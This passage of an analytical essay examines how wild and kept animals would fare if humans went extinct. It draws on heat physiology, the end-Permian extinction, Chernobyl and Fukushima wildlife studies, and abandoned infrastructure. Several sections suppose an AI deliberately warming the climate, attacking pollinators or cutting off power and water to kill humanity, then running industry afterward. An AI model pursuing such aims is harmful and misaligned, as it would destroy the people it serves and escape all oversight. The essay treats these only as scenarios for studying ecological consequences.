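Almost every animal needs its surroundings to stay within a certain temperature range, so an attack on the climate could harm more species than any natural disease. To kill every human by heat, as in RAND's warming scenario, the attack would have to make even the poles and high mountains too hot for people to survive, and the animals there would face the same heat. No published model seems to estimate how such an attack would affect wildlife, so the evidence comes from studies of how bodies cope with heat and from ancient periods of warming.

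### How heat kills animals

Mammals and birds constantly produce heat and have to get rid of it. Marino (2026), in *Homeothermy, microclimate and heat tolerance*, gives the balance as

S = M ± R ± C ± K − E

S is the heat that builds up in the body, M is the heat that metabolism produces, and E is the heat lost through evaporation. R, C and K are the heat exchanged by radiation, moving air and direct contact. An animal loses heat through its skin in cool air but gains heat when the air is hotter than its skin. It can then cool down only by sweating, panting or finding somewhere cooler. If the air is also humid, sweat evaporates slowly and the body keeps warming until organs fail.

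Wet-bulb temperature combines heat and humidity as the temperature to which evaporating water can cool the air. Sherwood and Huber proposed the best-known human limit, six hours at a wet-bulb temperature of 35 °C. According to *Observational and model evidence together support wide-spread exposure to noncompensable heat*, their simple climate model suggested that the world would have to warm by 5 to 7 °C before some places passed this limit every year. In later models, 3 to 4 °C of warming could be enough for places around the Persian Gulf and in South Asia to pass it occasionally.

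Real limits are often lower. In the chamber tests that Marino describes, people's body temperature began to climb steadily at wet-bulb temperatures of about 30 to 31 °C. *A physiological approach for assessing human survivability and liveability to heat* puts the survival limit at 25.8 to 34.1 °C for young adults and 21.9 to 33.7 °C for older ones. *The existential risk space of climate change* notes that heatwaves in Europe in 2003 and Russia in 2010 killed people at wet-bulb temperatures below 28 °C. But many people survived those heatwaves, and extinction depends on what the hardiest people could endure with shade and water.

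Reptiles, amphibians and insects produce little heat of their own, so humid air at 35 °C need not harm them. They die when their bodies get so hot that proteins and cell membranes stop working. Kaiho's preprint *Future diversity and lifespan of metazoans under global warming and oxygen depletion* puts this limit at 45 to 47 °C for cold-blooded land animals in the tropics and temperate regions, and 35 to 40 °C for those nearer the poles.

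Heat can also suffocate sea animals, because warm water holds less oxygen and a warmer body uses more. Penn, Deutsch and colleagues (2018), in *Temperature-dependent hypoxia explains biogeography and severity of end-Permian marine mass extinction*, combine the two effects in a number called the metabolic index:

Φ = A₀ × pO₂ / exp[−(E₀/k_B)(1/T − 1/T_ref)]

Here pO₂ is the oxygen pressure in the water, T is the water's temperature in kelvin, and k_B is Boltzmann's constant, which converts temperature to energy. For each species, 1/A₀ is the oxygen pressure it needs at rest at a reference temperature, T_ref, and E₀ measures how quickly that need grows with warming. When Φ is 1, an animal gets just enough oxygen to survive at rest. Feeding and breeding require 1.5 to 7 times as much, depending on the species.

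Suppose a fish needs a Φ of 3 to live normally and otherwise has the average traits that Penn's team found in 61 living species, with 1/A₀ at 4.5 kilopascals and E₀ at 0.4 electronvolts. At the reference temperature of 15 °C, in water with about 20 kilopascals of oxygen, its Φ is 4.4. Warming the water by 10 °C raises its oxygen needs by 72 per cent and lowers Φ to 2.6, so the fish could survive for a while but not feed and breed. If the water also lost half its oxygen, Φ would fall to 1.3, barely enough to keep the fish alive at rest.

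Animals that can stand the heat may still starve, because plants can spread to cooler places only as fast as their seeds travel and grow, while drought and fire kill the plants left behind. The harm from such shocks adds up even under ordinary warming. Potsdam Institute for Climate Impact Research's *A third of animal habitats on land could experience multiple extreme events* (2026) describes a study led by Stefanie Heinicke that projected that 36 per cent of land animals' present habitat could face several kinds of extreme event by 2085 if warming continues. After the Australian fires of 2019–20, plants and animals declined 27 to 40 per cent more where drought had come just before.

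Animals usually escape a changing climate by migrating. Some birds could fly to the Arctic within weeks, but they would find little to eat if the plants and insects they need had not yet arrived. Tortoises or forest beetles might need many generations to spread that far, and farmland, cities or a coastline could block their way.

### Which animals would die before people

People cope with heat fairly well because they sweat heavily, have little hair, and can build shelters and cooling machines. Mapping Ignorance's *How the age of mammals could end* (2023) suggests that the limit for humans and most other mammals could be a wet-bulb temperature as low as 31.5 °C. Moose reach their limit at 17 °C in still air, or 24 °C in wind.

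Mammals handle heat so differently that no single figure for heat tolerance applies to all of them. Marino describes gazelles that let their bodies warm by more than 4 °C while running, and the gerenuk, an antelope of dry thornbush that seems not to need drinking water. A person walking in great heat may need four litres of water a day or more, so gerenuks could easily outlive people in a hot, dry place without wells.

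Birds' body temperature of around 41 °C helps them lose heat to warm air, but they have no sweat glands, and small birds dehydrate quickly. *The body temperature of Tyrannosaurus rex* applies the 35 °C wet-bulb limit to most warm-blooded animals, so it gives no reason to expect birds as a group to fare much better than mammals.

| Group | Approximate heat limit | Compared with the last humans | Source |
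|---|---|---|---|
| Humans | wet-bulb 35 °C in theory, 30–31 °C in some tests | – | Marino |
| Moose | wet-bulb 17 °C in still air, 24 °C in wind | probably die before | Mapping Ignorance |
| Most other large mammals | wet-bulb perhaps 31.5 °C | many die before, some desert species after | Mapping Ignorance |
| Birds | wet-bulb about 35 °C | mixed | *The body temperature of Tyrannosaurus rex* |
| Reptiles, amphibians and insects of warm and temperate regions | 45–47 °C | many die after | Kaiho |
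| Fish and shellfish of warm and temperate seas | water at 40–45 °C, less if oxygen is low | mixed | Kaiho |
| Fish and shellfish of polar seas | water at 10–20 °C | probably die before | Kaiho |

The order of deaths in the table is inferred and assumes that heat itself kills the last people. Those people would probably be living near the poles in cooled or underground shelters, so most large mammals, which have no such protection, would already be dead. But failed harvests, or an AI that cut off power and water, could kill people much sooner. Many wild mammals in cooler regions might then outlive the last humans, although continued warming could kill them later.

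### The end-Permian extinction

The largest known extinction happened about 252 million years ago, at the end of the Permian period, when huge volcanic eruptions in Siberia released greenhouse gases. Kaiho (2022), in *Relationship between extinction magnitude and climate change*, estimates that the world warmed by an average of 14 °C, with rises of 10 °C at the sea surface and 22 °C on land. Between 80 and 86 per cent of marine species died out, as did 97 per cent of four-limbed land vertebrates. According to Kaiho's preprint, insects lost 35 per cent of their families, compared with 54 per cent for land vertebrates and 50 per cent for sea animals.

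Penn and colleagues tested whether heat and lack of oxygen could explain the losses at sea. In a climate model of the Permian world, they raised greenhouse gases all at once and kept them high for 3,000 years. The ocean lost 76 per cent of its oxygen, and the share of the sea floor with almost no oxygen rose from 0.1 to about 40 per cent. They then added imaginary animal types to the model ocean, with oxygen needs matching those of living species. A type with average traits lost more than 90 per cent of its habitat.

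The model predicted that extinction would be worst far from the equator. Tropical animals were already used to warm water with little oxygen and could move towards the poles as conditions there became similar, but polar animals had nowhere colder to go. The team then checked the fossil record and found this pattern, which nobody had described before. At least 75 per cent of genera (groups of closely related species) disappeared outside the tropics, and losses were about 20 per cent lower near the equator.

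The geographic match is stronger evidence than a match in total losses, because other explanations predict a different geographic pattern. In the model, algae growth fell by about 40 per cent, with the largest drop in the tropics, so hunger alone should have hit tropical animals hardest. Penn's team concluded that heat and lack of oxygen explain more than half of the disappearances from each region. Acidic water and the loss of prey probably contributed. However, the study relies on living animals to stand in for extinct ones, and nobody knows how much habitat a species can lose before it dies out.

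A deliberate attack would probably warm the sea much faster than the real eruptions did. Kaiho estimates that the sea surface warmed by 10 °C over about 20,000 years, although the rocks built up so slowly that they may not record quicker bursts. The same rise in one century would be 200 times as fast. Penn's simulation raises greenhouse gases suddenly, so its speed resembles that of an attack more closely than the eruptions' speed did. Even in that simulation, the deep ocean took some 300 years to reach its most stagnant state, so many deep-sea animals might suffocate long after the last human had died.

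The starting temperature would also be different. Kaiho's preprint puts the hottest global average of the end-Permian at 36 °C and today's average at 14 °C, so another rise of 14 °C would bring the average only to 28 °C. Some land vertebrates, including relatives of the mammals, survived the Permian peak, which suggests that heat alone would have to be extraordinary to kill every human. But many of today's species are adapted to a cool world and could die at temperatures that Permian animals tolerated.

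### How much warming causes a mass extinction

In his 2022 paper, which is separate from his forecast of species losses after nuclear war, Kaiho also compared the end-Permian with five other crises. He estimated sea temperatures from the chemistry of fossils and rocks, converted them to global and land averages with the help of a climate model, and compared those averages with the share of animals that died out.

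| Crisis | Million years ago | Global temperature change | Marine species lost | Four-limbed land species lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| End-Ordovician | 445–444 | +10 °C | 68–77% | none existed |
| Late Devonian | 372 | −7 °C | 42–69% | too few to measure |
| End-Guadalupian | 260 | +6 °C | 11% | 38% |
| End-Permian | 252 | +14 °C | 80–86% | 97% |
| End-Triassic | 201 | −8 °C | 70–73% | 70% |
| End-Cretaceous | 66 | −10 °C | 68–72% | 67% |

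Larger temperature changes coincided with larger extinctions, whether the world warmed or cooled. For genera, the correlation was 0.92 to 0.95 at sea and 0.95 on land, where 1 is a perfect linear relationship. Kaiho concluded that major extinctions, which he defined as the loss of more than 60 per cent of species, occur with at least 7 °C of cooling or 7 to 9 °C of warming. He thought that warming probably had to reach 9 °C for a major extinction at sea. These figures are thresholds, and the worst major extinction coincided with a change of 14 °C.

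The warming threshold is less certain than the correlation suggests. None of the crises had warming between 6 and 10 °C, so the 9 °C figure comes from a line drawn across that gap. For land vertebrates, the gap runs from 6 to 14 °C. Kaiho also used only crises in which temperature and extinction changed together, which excludes warm periods that killed few species and makes the correlation look stronger.

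The correlation also can't separate the effects of temperature from those of other damage. Big eruptions can cause acid rain, destroy ozone, block sunlight and remove oxygen from the sea, and larger ones tend to do more of each. Kaiho accepts that one of these could be the main cause even where the rocks show evidence only of warming. Gases released without dust or acid might therefore kill fewer species than an eruption that caused the same warming, though they could kill more if they acted faster.

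In the warm crises with data for both land and sea, land vertebrates lost a larger share of their species than sea animals did. This finding seems more robust because physics supports it, as land warms about twice as much as the sea for the same global temperature rise. Sea animals are, however, more sensitive to each degree of warming in their own habitat, perhaps because they have fewer places to escape the heat. Deliberate warming would probably harm land animals first and most severely, and losses at sea would catch up over the following centuries.

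Ordinary climate change is unlikely to reach these levels soon. Kaiho does not expect 9 °C of warming before 2500 even in the worst standard scenario. Penn and colleagues calculated that by 2300 high emissions could cause 35 to 50 per cent of the upper-ocean warming needed to explain most of the end-Permian losses. According to Scimex's *If climate change doesn't get us, the supercontinent will*, most of the planet would remain habitable for mammals even with extreme human-caused warming.

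### Heat that lasts for thousands of years

Extreme warming may be worse for animals than a nuclear winter that killed as many in its first years, because the warming would last longer. Kaiho estimates that the cold after the end-Cretaceous impact lasted about ten years, while warming after large eruptions lasted 10,000 to 100,000 years. Very few species that could lie dormant through a dark decade could do so for centuries, so the rest would have to move or adapt to the heat.

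Long-lasting damage could greatly increase the harm to animals. In the earlier example, a nuclear winter halved the number of wild birds and they recovered in ten years, for a loss of 125 billion bird-years. If heat kept the birds at half their number for 10,000 years, the loss would be 250 trillion bird-years, two thousand times as many, even though the initial deaths were the same.

That calculation assumes that other birds would not replace those that died. A warm world can support abundant life once its species are adapted to the heat. Mapping Ignorance describes a warm period about 50 million years ago, when the world heated by about 5 °C for around 100,000 years, and Kaiho says it caused no significant extinctions at sea. Animal populations could recover long before the climate did, especially those of insects and other animals that breed fast. Lasting heat therefore does the most harm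 if it exceeds what the surviving species, or the plants they eat, can tolerate.

*Climate extremes likely to drive land mammal extinction during next supercontinent assembly* (Farnsworth, Lo and Valdes, 2023) models heat of this kind. In about 250 million years, the continents will have merged into one, and the sun will be about 2.5 per cent brighter. Under the paper's projections, heat and humidity would then exceed what mammals can tolerate and probably cause their mass extinction. An attack would be far quicker and would happen with the continents in their present positions, so the paper is only a guide to what mammals can tolerate. It does show that they might not recover from permanent heat.

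The planet would stay warm long after the last human died, because greenhouse gases would remain in the air until natural processes removed them and the sea would slowly release the heat it had absorbed. Nobody would be left to speed up the cooling, unless the AI did so to benefit its own machines.

### Where animals might survive

The deep sea may be a poor refuge, even though it is cold and changes slowly. In Penn's simulation, the deepest water lost nearly all its oxygen because warm surface water no longer sank and carried oxygen down. Most deep-sea animals also eat dead matter that drifts down from above, so they would go hungry if life near the surface collapsed. Even around hot vents, where bacteria make food without sunlight, many animals need oxygen from the surface.

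Animals already living in polar seas would be among the first to die, but land animals from further south could move into the far north of Canada and Siberia. Forests grew inside the Arctic Circle during past warm periods, though the newcomers would still have to survive months of winter darkness. Most land animals could not reach Antarctica, and its ice would take centuries or longer to melt.

Burrows offer some protection from heat. Kaiho calculates in a preprint that at 2.5 metres down, the hottest month is only about 2 °C warmer than the yearly average, compared with nearly 8 °C at a depth of one metre. But most underground animals today live in about the top ten centimetres of soil, and many of the rest come up to feed. Mountains are also cooler, but they have less room towards the top, and species already at the summit can't climb higher.

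On land, small animals that live in soil, breed fast and eat dead matter seem most likely to survive. If they are sentient, much of the world's sentient animal life could survive a climate that killed every person and nearly every large mammal.

### Attacks on food webs and pollinators

An AI might instead try to starve people by destroying the species they depend on. Losing bees and other pollinators would ruin many fruit and vegetable crops, but wheat, rice and maize don't need insect pollination. Diets would get much worse and many people might die, but a pollinator collapse alone would be unlikely to kill everyone.

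An attack on pollinating insects could be worse for wild animals than for people, and could do wildlife lasting harm even if it failed against people. Many wild flowering plants need insects to set seed, and animals that eat their fruit, seeds or nectar can't switch to stored grain. Long-lived trees might stand for decades without producing seedlings, so the forest and its animals would decline slowly, perhaps after the attacker had moved on to other methods.

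A wider collapse of food webs could kill more people, but a famine severe enough to starve everyone would probably starve most large animals too. Penn's team points out that even a species that tolerates heat and low oxygen can die out if it depends on one that doesn't. Specialist species would be in the most danger, while rats, crows and cockroaches could live for some time on what others left behind.

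### Harm as a side effect of industry

An AI could do similar damage without aiming at people. Factories, mines and solar farms would take land from animals, and enough industry would also warm the planet through its gases or the heat of its machines. The construction in *AI 2027* is one example. Such damage falls outside collateral harm, but it is just as bad for the animals. The main difference is when the damage stops. An AI that heated the planet to kill people would have no further reason to do so once they were dead, whereas one that heated it by running factories would continue for as long as it wanted their products.

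## Killing humans alone

If a quiet, targeted extinction killed everyone within days or weeks, wild animals would no longer be fished, hunted or hit by vehicles, but nobody would look after reactors, chemical tanks or dams. The climate would also change, because power stations and factories would stop producing smoke that currently offsets some of the warming from greenhouse gases. Kept animals would also be badly harmed, for different reasons.

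### Pressures that would stop

Fishing probably kills more wild vertebrates than anything else people do. *Estimating global numbers of fishes caught from the wild annually* (Mood and Brooke, 2024) puts the catch at 1.1 to 2.2 trillion fish a year. Many of these are small, short-lived fish such as anchovies, and predators would soon have eaten a lot of them anyway. The end of fishing would therefore prevent far fewer excess deaths than the size of the catch suggests.

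An end to fishing would help large, slow-growing fish more than small ones. Most trawlers stayed out of the North Sea during the Second World War, and more of its cod, haddock and whiting lived to old age. But large fish eat small ones, and *Human extinction’s impact on non-human animals remains largely underexplored* mentions the possibility that fishing has increased the total number of fish. If it has, the total could fall once fishing stopped. Nets and traps already in the water would also keep catching animals until the gear broke up.

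On land, hunting keeps many populations far below the size their habitat could support. Benítez-López, Alkemade and colleagues (2017), in *The impact of hunting on tropical mammal and bird populations*, combined 176 studies and found 83 per cent fewer mammals and 58 per cent fewer birds in hunted areas than in unhunted ones. Once hunting stopped, forest pigs and rodents could recover within a few years, but apes and tapirs, which usually have one baby at a time, would take decades.

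Vehicles would stop killing animals almost immediately. Grilo and colleagues estimated in *Roadkill risk and population vulnerability in European birds and mammals* (2020) that vehicles could kill 194 million birds and 29 million mammals a year in Europe alone. Birds would still fly into windows, although fewer might at night once buildings were no longer lit.

Farmers use roughly 3.5 million tonnes of pesticide ingredients a year, according to the UN's Food and Agriculture Organization. Spraying would stop at once, but some residues would stay in the soil for years. Insects would benefit first, followed by the birds and bats that eat them. Poisoned bait would also run out. *The Chornobyl Exclusion Zone as a wildlife refuge* (Kudrenko, Bischof et al., 2026) suggests that widespread use of rat poison may be one reason foxes are scarce in northern Ukraine.

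Land clearance would stop too. The same UN agency estimates that people cleared about 10.9 million hectares of forest a year over the past decade, an area slightly larger than Iceland. Existing fields would change more gradually. In the first year, rats, geese and deer could eat unharvested crops, and then weeds and shrubs would take over. Some wild animals would be worse off without people and their farms. Kudrenko's team found that moose, red deer and wild boar were more likely to live in places with more cropland nearby, and house sparrows depend heavily on people for food and nest sites.

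A few species would lose protection they depend on. New Zealanders trap stoats and rats to keep flightless birds alive, and some of those birds could disappear within decades if the trapping stopped. Foxes became more common in Western Europe after vaccination campaigns against rabies, and the disease could return once nobody put out vaccine baits.

### Machinery without staff

No one has tested what happens when a whole industrial region is abandoned, so the engineering evidence comes from accidents in which power or staff were missing for hours, days or occasionally years. The journalist Alan Weisman filled many of the gaps in *The World Without Us* (2007), the best-known popular account, by asking experts what they expected. He predicted that New York's subway would flood within days, which is easy to believe because its tunnels already need pumps to stay dry. He also expected the world's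 nuclear plants to burn or melt, which is harder to assess because the outcome depends on each plant's design and on whether its staff shut it down before they died.

The timescales in this table are inferences from accidents and from how the equipment works.

| System | When failures would probably begin | Reach | Main evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Power grids | hours to days | whole regions, with little direct effect on wild animals | blackout in Spain and Portugal, 2025 |
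| Chemicals that need cooling | days | the site and nearby rivers | fire at Crosby, Texas, 2017 |
| Reactor cores | hours to about two weeks | tens of kilometres, further downwind | Fukushima, 2011 |
| Spent-fuel pools | weeks, or never for old fuel | possibly further than a reactor accident | Fukushima, 2011, and Chernobyl, 2022 |
| Fires that nobody fights | the next dry season | forests, grassland and towns | wildfire records |
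| Oil wells, pipelines and tankers | days to decades | coasts and open sea | Deepwater Horizon, 2010, and the tanker Safer |
| Dams | the next large flood, or centuries later | the valley downstream | Kakhovka, 2023 |

A power grid has to match supply to demand at every moment. Spain and Portugal lost nearly all their electricity within seconds in April 2025, even though operators were on duty. Without staff, coal plants would run out of prepared fuel and small faults would go unrepaired. Some dams and solar panels might keep powering local circuits for much longer.

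Reactors normally shut down automatically when the grid fails, but their fuel goes on producing heat as radioactive atoms decay. A standard approximation gives the remaining heat as a fraction of full power:

P(t)/P₀ ≈ 0.062 × [t^(−0.2) − (t + T)^(−0.2)]

Here t is the time since shutdown and T is how long the reactor had been running, both in seconds. One day after shutdown, a reactor that had produced 3,000 megawatts of heat for a year would still produce about 13 megawatts, and after a month it would produce about 4. Thirteen megawatts can boil away 500 tonnes of water a day, so pumps have to keep replacing or cooling the water. In 2011, a tsunami disabled most of the backup generators at Fukushima in Japan, and three cores melted within about four days. Many plants store enough diesel for roughly a week, and some newer designs can cool themselves for several days without power or staff.

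Used fuel also needs cooling, but it produces less heat and sits in pools that hold a lot of water, which would usually take weeks to boil down to the fuel. Fuel that has cooled for long enough may never overheat. When Chernobyl's pool lost outside power during the Russian occupation in 2022, the International Atomic Energy Agency judged that the water alone could carry away the heat, because the fuel was more than twenty years old.

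The world has a little over 400 working power reactors. If each contaminated as much land as the Chernobyl exclusion zone, which covers 4,200 square kilometres, the total would be about 1.7 million square kilometres, or just over 1 per cent of the world's land. The real area could be smaller, because many reactors share a site and some would not melt down, or larger, if fuel pools burned. The effect on animals would depend on how well wildlife copes with contaminated land, which researchers have studied at Chernobyl and Fukushima.

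Chemical plants could fail sooner than reactors. In 2017, floods cut the power to a plant at Crosby in Texas, and refrigerated chemicals caught fire within days of losing their cooling. Rivers can carry the damage much further. In 1986, water used to fight a warehouse fire near Basel washed pesticides into the Rhine, where they killed eels for hundreds of kilometres. If nobody fought such a fire, more of the poison would go into the air and less into the river, at least until it rained.

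Many oil wells would stop flowing because they need pumps to bring up the oil. A high-pressure well that burst would be much worse. BP's Deepwater Horizon well spilled oil into the Gulf of Mexico for 87 days before engineers capped it, and without them it would have continued until the pressure fell. Storage tanks and ships would fail more slowly, through corrosion. The Safer, a tanker off Yemen holding more than a million barrels of oil, went largely without maintenance from 2015 and still hadn't broken up when a UN operation emptied it in 2023, so spills from abandoned tankers might be spread over decades.

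A dam is most at risk when a flood arrives and nobody opens the spillway gates. Water pouring over an earth dam can cut through it within hours, while a solid concrete dam may stand for centuries. When an explosion destroyed Ukraine's Kakhovka dam in 2023, the flood drowned animals downstream and the draining reservoir stranded fish upstream. Young willows soon covered much of the empty reservoir, which gave land animals new habitat.

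Without people, fewer fires would start, but those that did could burn longer. People started 84 per cent of recorded wildfires in the United States between 1992 and 2012. Large fires in the Chornobyl zone in 2020 also began when people illegally burned stubble outside it. Kudrenko and colleagues report that later that year, cameras were more likely to record red deer and wild horses in burned forest, perhaps because fresh plants had grown there. Slow animals would have had less chance of escaping the flames.

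Most failures of abandoned machinery would harm a single river, coast or district, whereas fishing, hunting and farming affect most of the planet. In the first decades, wild animals would therefore probably gain more from the end of these activities than they would lose from the failures, except for species that live only near a disaster.

### If an AI kept the infrastructure running

An AI that maintained reactors, chemical plants and dams could prevent the worst accidents, and electricity would keep flowing. But its trucks could still hit animals, and its industry would still take up land. Whether wild animals fared better than on an abandoned planet would depend on how much industry the AI ran. It would have little reason to fish, hunt or grow crops, so if its industry stayed small, wild animals would still get most of the relief that human extinction would bring them.

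An AI might also maintain only what it needed. A data centre can run without spent-fuel pools or oil tankers, so those could fail while the computers kept working. Even to close nuclear plants safely, an AI would have to cool recently used fuel for years.

### Aerosol unmasking

Aerosol unmasking is the quick warming that follows when industrial particles stop entering the air. Most of these particles come from sulphur in coal and oil. They reflect sunlight and also brighten clouds by making their droplets smaller and more numerous. Rain would clear the particles within weeks of power stations, ships and factories stopping.

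The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, a UN body that assesses climate research, estimated in 2021 that aerosols reduced the energy reaching the Earth by about 1.1 watts per square metre. It also estimated that doubling carbon dioxide adds 3.9 watts and that gradual doubling warms the world by 1.8 °C by the time it is complete. Removing the aerosols would therefore cause warming of roughly

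ΔT ≈ 1.1 × 1.8 / 3.9 ≈ 0.5 °C

In *Climate impacts from a removal of anthropogenic aerosol emissions* (2018), Samset, Sand and colleagues found a wider range using four climate models. In those models, the world warmed by 0.5 to 1.1 °C and rainfall increased by 2 to 4.6 per cent. China and the shipping industry have cut their sulphur emissions since the years the models represent, so removing the rest would probably have a smaller effect.

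Carbon dioxide emissions would stop at the same time, but the gas already in the air would take far longer to disappear. *Is there warming in the pipeline?* (MacDougall, Frölicher and colleagues, 2020) compared models in which only carbon dioxide emissions end. Fifty years later, the average temperature change was close to zero, and individual models ranged from 0.36 °C of cooling to 0.29 °C of warming. Methane disappears within a couple of decades. Most of its human sources, including livestock, would shrink or end, though leaking wells could add some.

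Dvorak, Armour and colleagues (2022) combined these effects in *Estimating the timing of geophysical commitment to 1.5 and 2.0 °C of global warming*. When all emissions stop at once in their model, the temperature peaks within a decade and then slowly falls. The decade of warming could harm corals and mountain animals that already live near their heat limits. But half a degree is far less than the 7 to 9 °C that Kaiho linked to major extinctions, and the world would also have kept warming if people had survived. At a recent rate of about a quarter of a degree per decade, that warming would add the same half degree in twenty years. If unmasking added 1.1 °C, warming at that rate would take more than forty years to match it.

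If an AI kept burning coal, the haze would remain and carbon dioxide would keep building up. An AI that ran on clean power would let the haze clear, revealing the warming it had masked, just as would happen if the world were abandoned.

### Wildlife at Chernobyl

The best-known place that people have abandoned is the land around the Chernobyl nuclear plant, where a reactor exploded in 1986. *Long-term census data reveal abundant wildlife populations at Chernobyl*, a 2015 paper by Deryabina and colleagues, says that 116,000 people had to leave 4,200 square kilometres permanently. The team found that moose, roe deer, red deer and wild boar were about as common there as in four uncontaminated nature reserves in the region, and wolves were more than seven times as common. Earlier helicopter surveys found that the numbers of moose, roe deer and boar rose between one and ten years after the accident.

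A former farming region with a wrecked reactor can support about as many deer as nature reserves, and Deryabina's team found no sign that radiation had reduced the number of mammals. This comparison probably understates how much abandonment helps animals, because the reserves also protect their animals from people.

Kudrenko and colleagues set up cameras at 174 sites in northern Ukraine in 2020 and 2021, about half in the exclusion zone and the rest in smaller reserves, parks and the surrounding unprotected countryside. People appeared in 20 of the zone's 19,832 photographs, compared with 160 of 1,330 from unprotected land. All 40 pictures of lynx and 111 of the 113 pictures of wolves came from the zone or the neighbouring Drevlianskyi reserve, which also restricts access because of radiation. Raw photograph counts exaggerate the difference, since the zone had more cameras and an animal can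 pass one repeatedly. Using statistical models that allowed for animals the cameras missed, the researchers still estimated that lynx used 74 per cent of sites in the zone, compared with 19 per cent in two of the small western reserves.

The zone is also larger and more continuous than the other protected areas, and the team sampled most of it a year before the others, so the absence of people can't explain the whole gap. Small reserves had roughly the same mix of mammals as unprotected land. This suggests that reserves do little for large mammals if they are too small or if people still use them heavily, and neither would be a problem in a world without humans.

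Rare birds have returned too. According to Hindustan Times' *40 years on from the disaster*, greater spotted eagles had vanished from the area by the time of the accident, but at least 13 pairs now nest in the Belarusian part of the zone. Some of the recovery needed human help, which would not be available after human extinction. Conservationists released European bison in the 1990s and Przewalski's horses, a wild species from central Asia, in 1998 and 1999.

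### The dispute over radiation

Other researchers argue that radiation has reduced the zone's wildlife. Anders Møller and Timothy Mousseau counted mammal tracks in the snow at 161 sites in and near the zone in February 2009 and found fewer where radiation was higher. In *Dose reconstruction supports the interpretation of decreased abundance of mammals* (2020), Beaugelin-Seiller, Garnier-Laplace and colleagues reanalysed 145 of these sites. They estimated the dose that 12 species would have received, including radiation from inside their bodies, instead of using the radiation level measured at each site. Mammals were still scarcer at higher doses, after allowing for ground cover and the time since the last snowfall. Some doses were high enough to make reproduction less successful.

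The reanalysis has better dose estimates, but it isn't an independent check of the original finding, because it uses the same short census and Møller and Mousseau co-wrote it. The counts were also too small to analyse most species separately. The most contaminated sites were near the town of Pripyat, where roads, ruins and workers could also affect animals.

Both groups could still be partly right, since they make different comparisons. If removing people tripled the number of animals, and radiation then reduced that number by a third in the most contaminated places, those places would have a third fewer animals than cleaner parts of the zone but twice as many as before the evacuation. Deryabina's results would fit the overall increase, and Møller and Mousseau's would fit the local shortage.

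Population counts also don't measure the health of individual animals. *Signatures of Radiation‐Induced Stress and Putative Selection on Immune Targets*, a 2026 study of the zone's wolves, reports signs of stress from radiation and possible evolution in immune genes. Møller and Mousseau have found fewer birds and insects in contaminated places, and *Unusual evolution of tree frog populations in the Chernobyl exclusion zone* concludes that scientists still disagree about the long-term effects on populations. The early damage was clearer, as radiation killed the pines of the "red forest", which covered about 10 square kilometres near the plant.

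The zone has not been entirely free of people either. *Radioactive contamination in feral dogs in the Chernobyl exclusion zone* describes it as an active work site with tens of thousands of tourists before the Russian invasion of 2022. Clean-up crews also left heavy metals, pesticides and asbestos, according to *Contrasting pathogen prevalence between tick and dog populations at Chornobyl*. An accident at an unattended reactor would not bring this extra pollution, but nobody would be there to bury waste or enclose the ruined reactor.

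### Camera traps at Fukushima

Fukushima provides a second test in a different landscape, with mountains, coast and abandoned rice fields. The government ordered 164,845 people to leave after the 2011 nuclear accident. Phillip Lyons and colleagues later placed cameras at 106 sites in three kinds of area, one where people could not live, one with restricted access and one where people still lived. Savannah River Ecology Laboratory's *Study shows animal life thriving around Fukushima* reports that the cameras took more than 267,000 photographs of over 20 species in 120 days. About 26,000 photographs of wild boar came from the empty area, 13,000 from the restricted area and 7,000 from the inhabited one. Raccoons, martens and macaques also appeared more often where there were fewer people.

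*Rewilding of Fukushima's human evacuation zone* found no sign that radiation had reduced populations of medium and large mammals or of pheasants and their relatives. Human activity, elevation and habitat explained differences in the animals' numbers better than radiation did. But nobody had counted the animals before the accident, and the study did not assess their health. It also can't separate the effect of people's absence from the benefit of feeding on abandoned farms.

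Japanese serow, goat-like mammals that usually avoid people, went against the trend and appeared most often in inhabited uplands. The researchers suggest that the serow were avoiding the growing number of boar, so a world without people could be worse for some wild species because their competitors would thrive. *Introgression dynamics from invasive pigs into wild boar* describes how escaped farm pigs bred with Fukushima's wild boar. Similar interbreeding could happen in many places if farm animals got loose.

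### The 2020 lockdowns

During the COVID-19 lockdowns, far fewer people were out, but roads and buildings remained. *Behavioral responses of terrestrial mammals to COVID-19 lockdowns* (Tucker, Schipper and colleagues, 2023) used satellite tracking collars to compare the movements of 2,300 mammals of 43 species in spring 2020 with the same weeks of 2019. On average, neither their typical movements nor their distance from roads changed.

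The effects were clearer in certain places and on the longest movements. The longest distances animals covered in an hour fell by 12 per cent, perhaps because they had fewer people to run from. Under strict lockdowns, the longest ten-day movements increased by 73 per cent, which suggests animals could cross roads and other barriers more easily. Under moderately strict lockdowns, these movements became shorter, possibly because people who couldn't go elsewhere crowded into parks. In heavily developed areas, mammals came 36 per cent closer to roads. *Understanding mammal avoidance of human settlements*, a study of 586 tracked animals, found a similar change around buildings, again only in developed areas.

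People protect some prey animals from predators. Ground squirrels became more fearful during lockdowns, according to *Human presence shifts the landscape of fear for a free‐living mammal*, presumably because fewer people were around to keep predators away. Across 163 species, *Mammal responses to global changes in human activity vary by trophic group* found that mammals were less active around people in undeveloped areas but more active around them in developed ones. The animals that remain near towns may be those that tolerate or benefit from people.

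The lockdown studies measured where and when animals moved over a period of weeks, too short for almost any population to grow. Most of the animals in Tucker's study were in Europe and North America, and farming continued around them. The results show how quickly some mammals would start to use roadsides and town edges after people disappeared, but not how many more animals would survive. In Panama, a lockdown removed nearly everyone from Barro Colorado Island, a research reserve where the usual visitors don't hunt. The main finding of the resulting study is its title, *Mammals tolerate harmless human presence*. If that holds elsewhere, wild mammals would gain much more from the end of hunting, traffic and land clearance than from the absence of people alone.

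## How quickly people die: kept animals and hunted animals

Whichever route killed people, a fast extinction would tend to be worse for kept animals and a slow one worse for wild animals. If everyone died within days, billions of kept animals would be left shut in without fresh air, water or food, while wild animals would be free of hunters almost at once. If people took months or years to die, they would eat or cull most of their livestock first. Fewer animals would then die in locked sheds, but hungry people would hunt and fish wherever they could.

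### When the fans stop

After a sudden human extinction, the equipment in most farm buildings would keep running until the power failed, probably within hours or days. Large farms often have generators that start automatically and run until the diesel is gone. After that, animals in closed sheds would be in danger first, because they depend on fans to remove their body heat and moisture.

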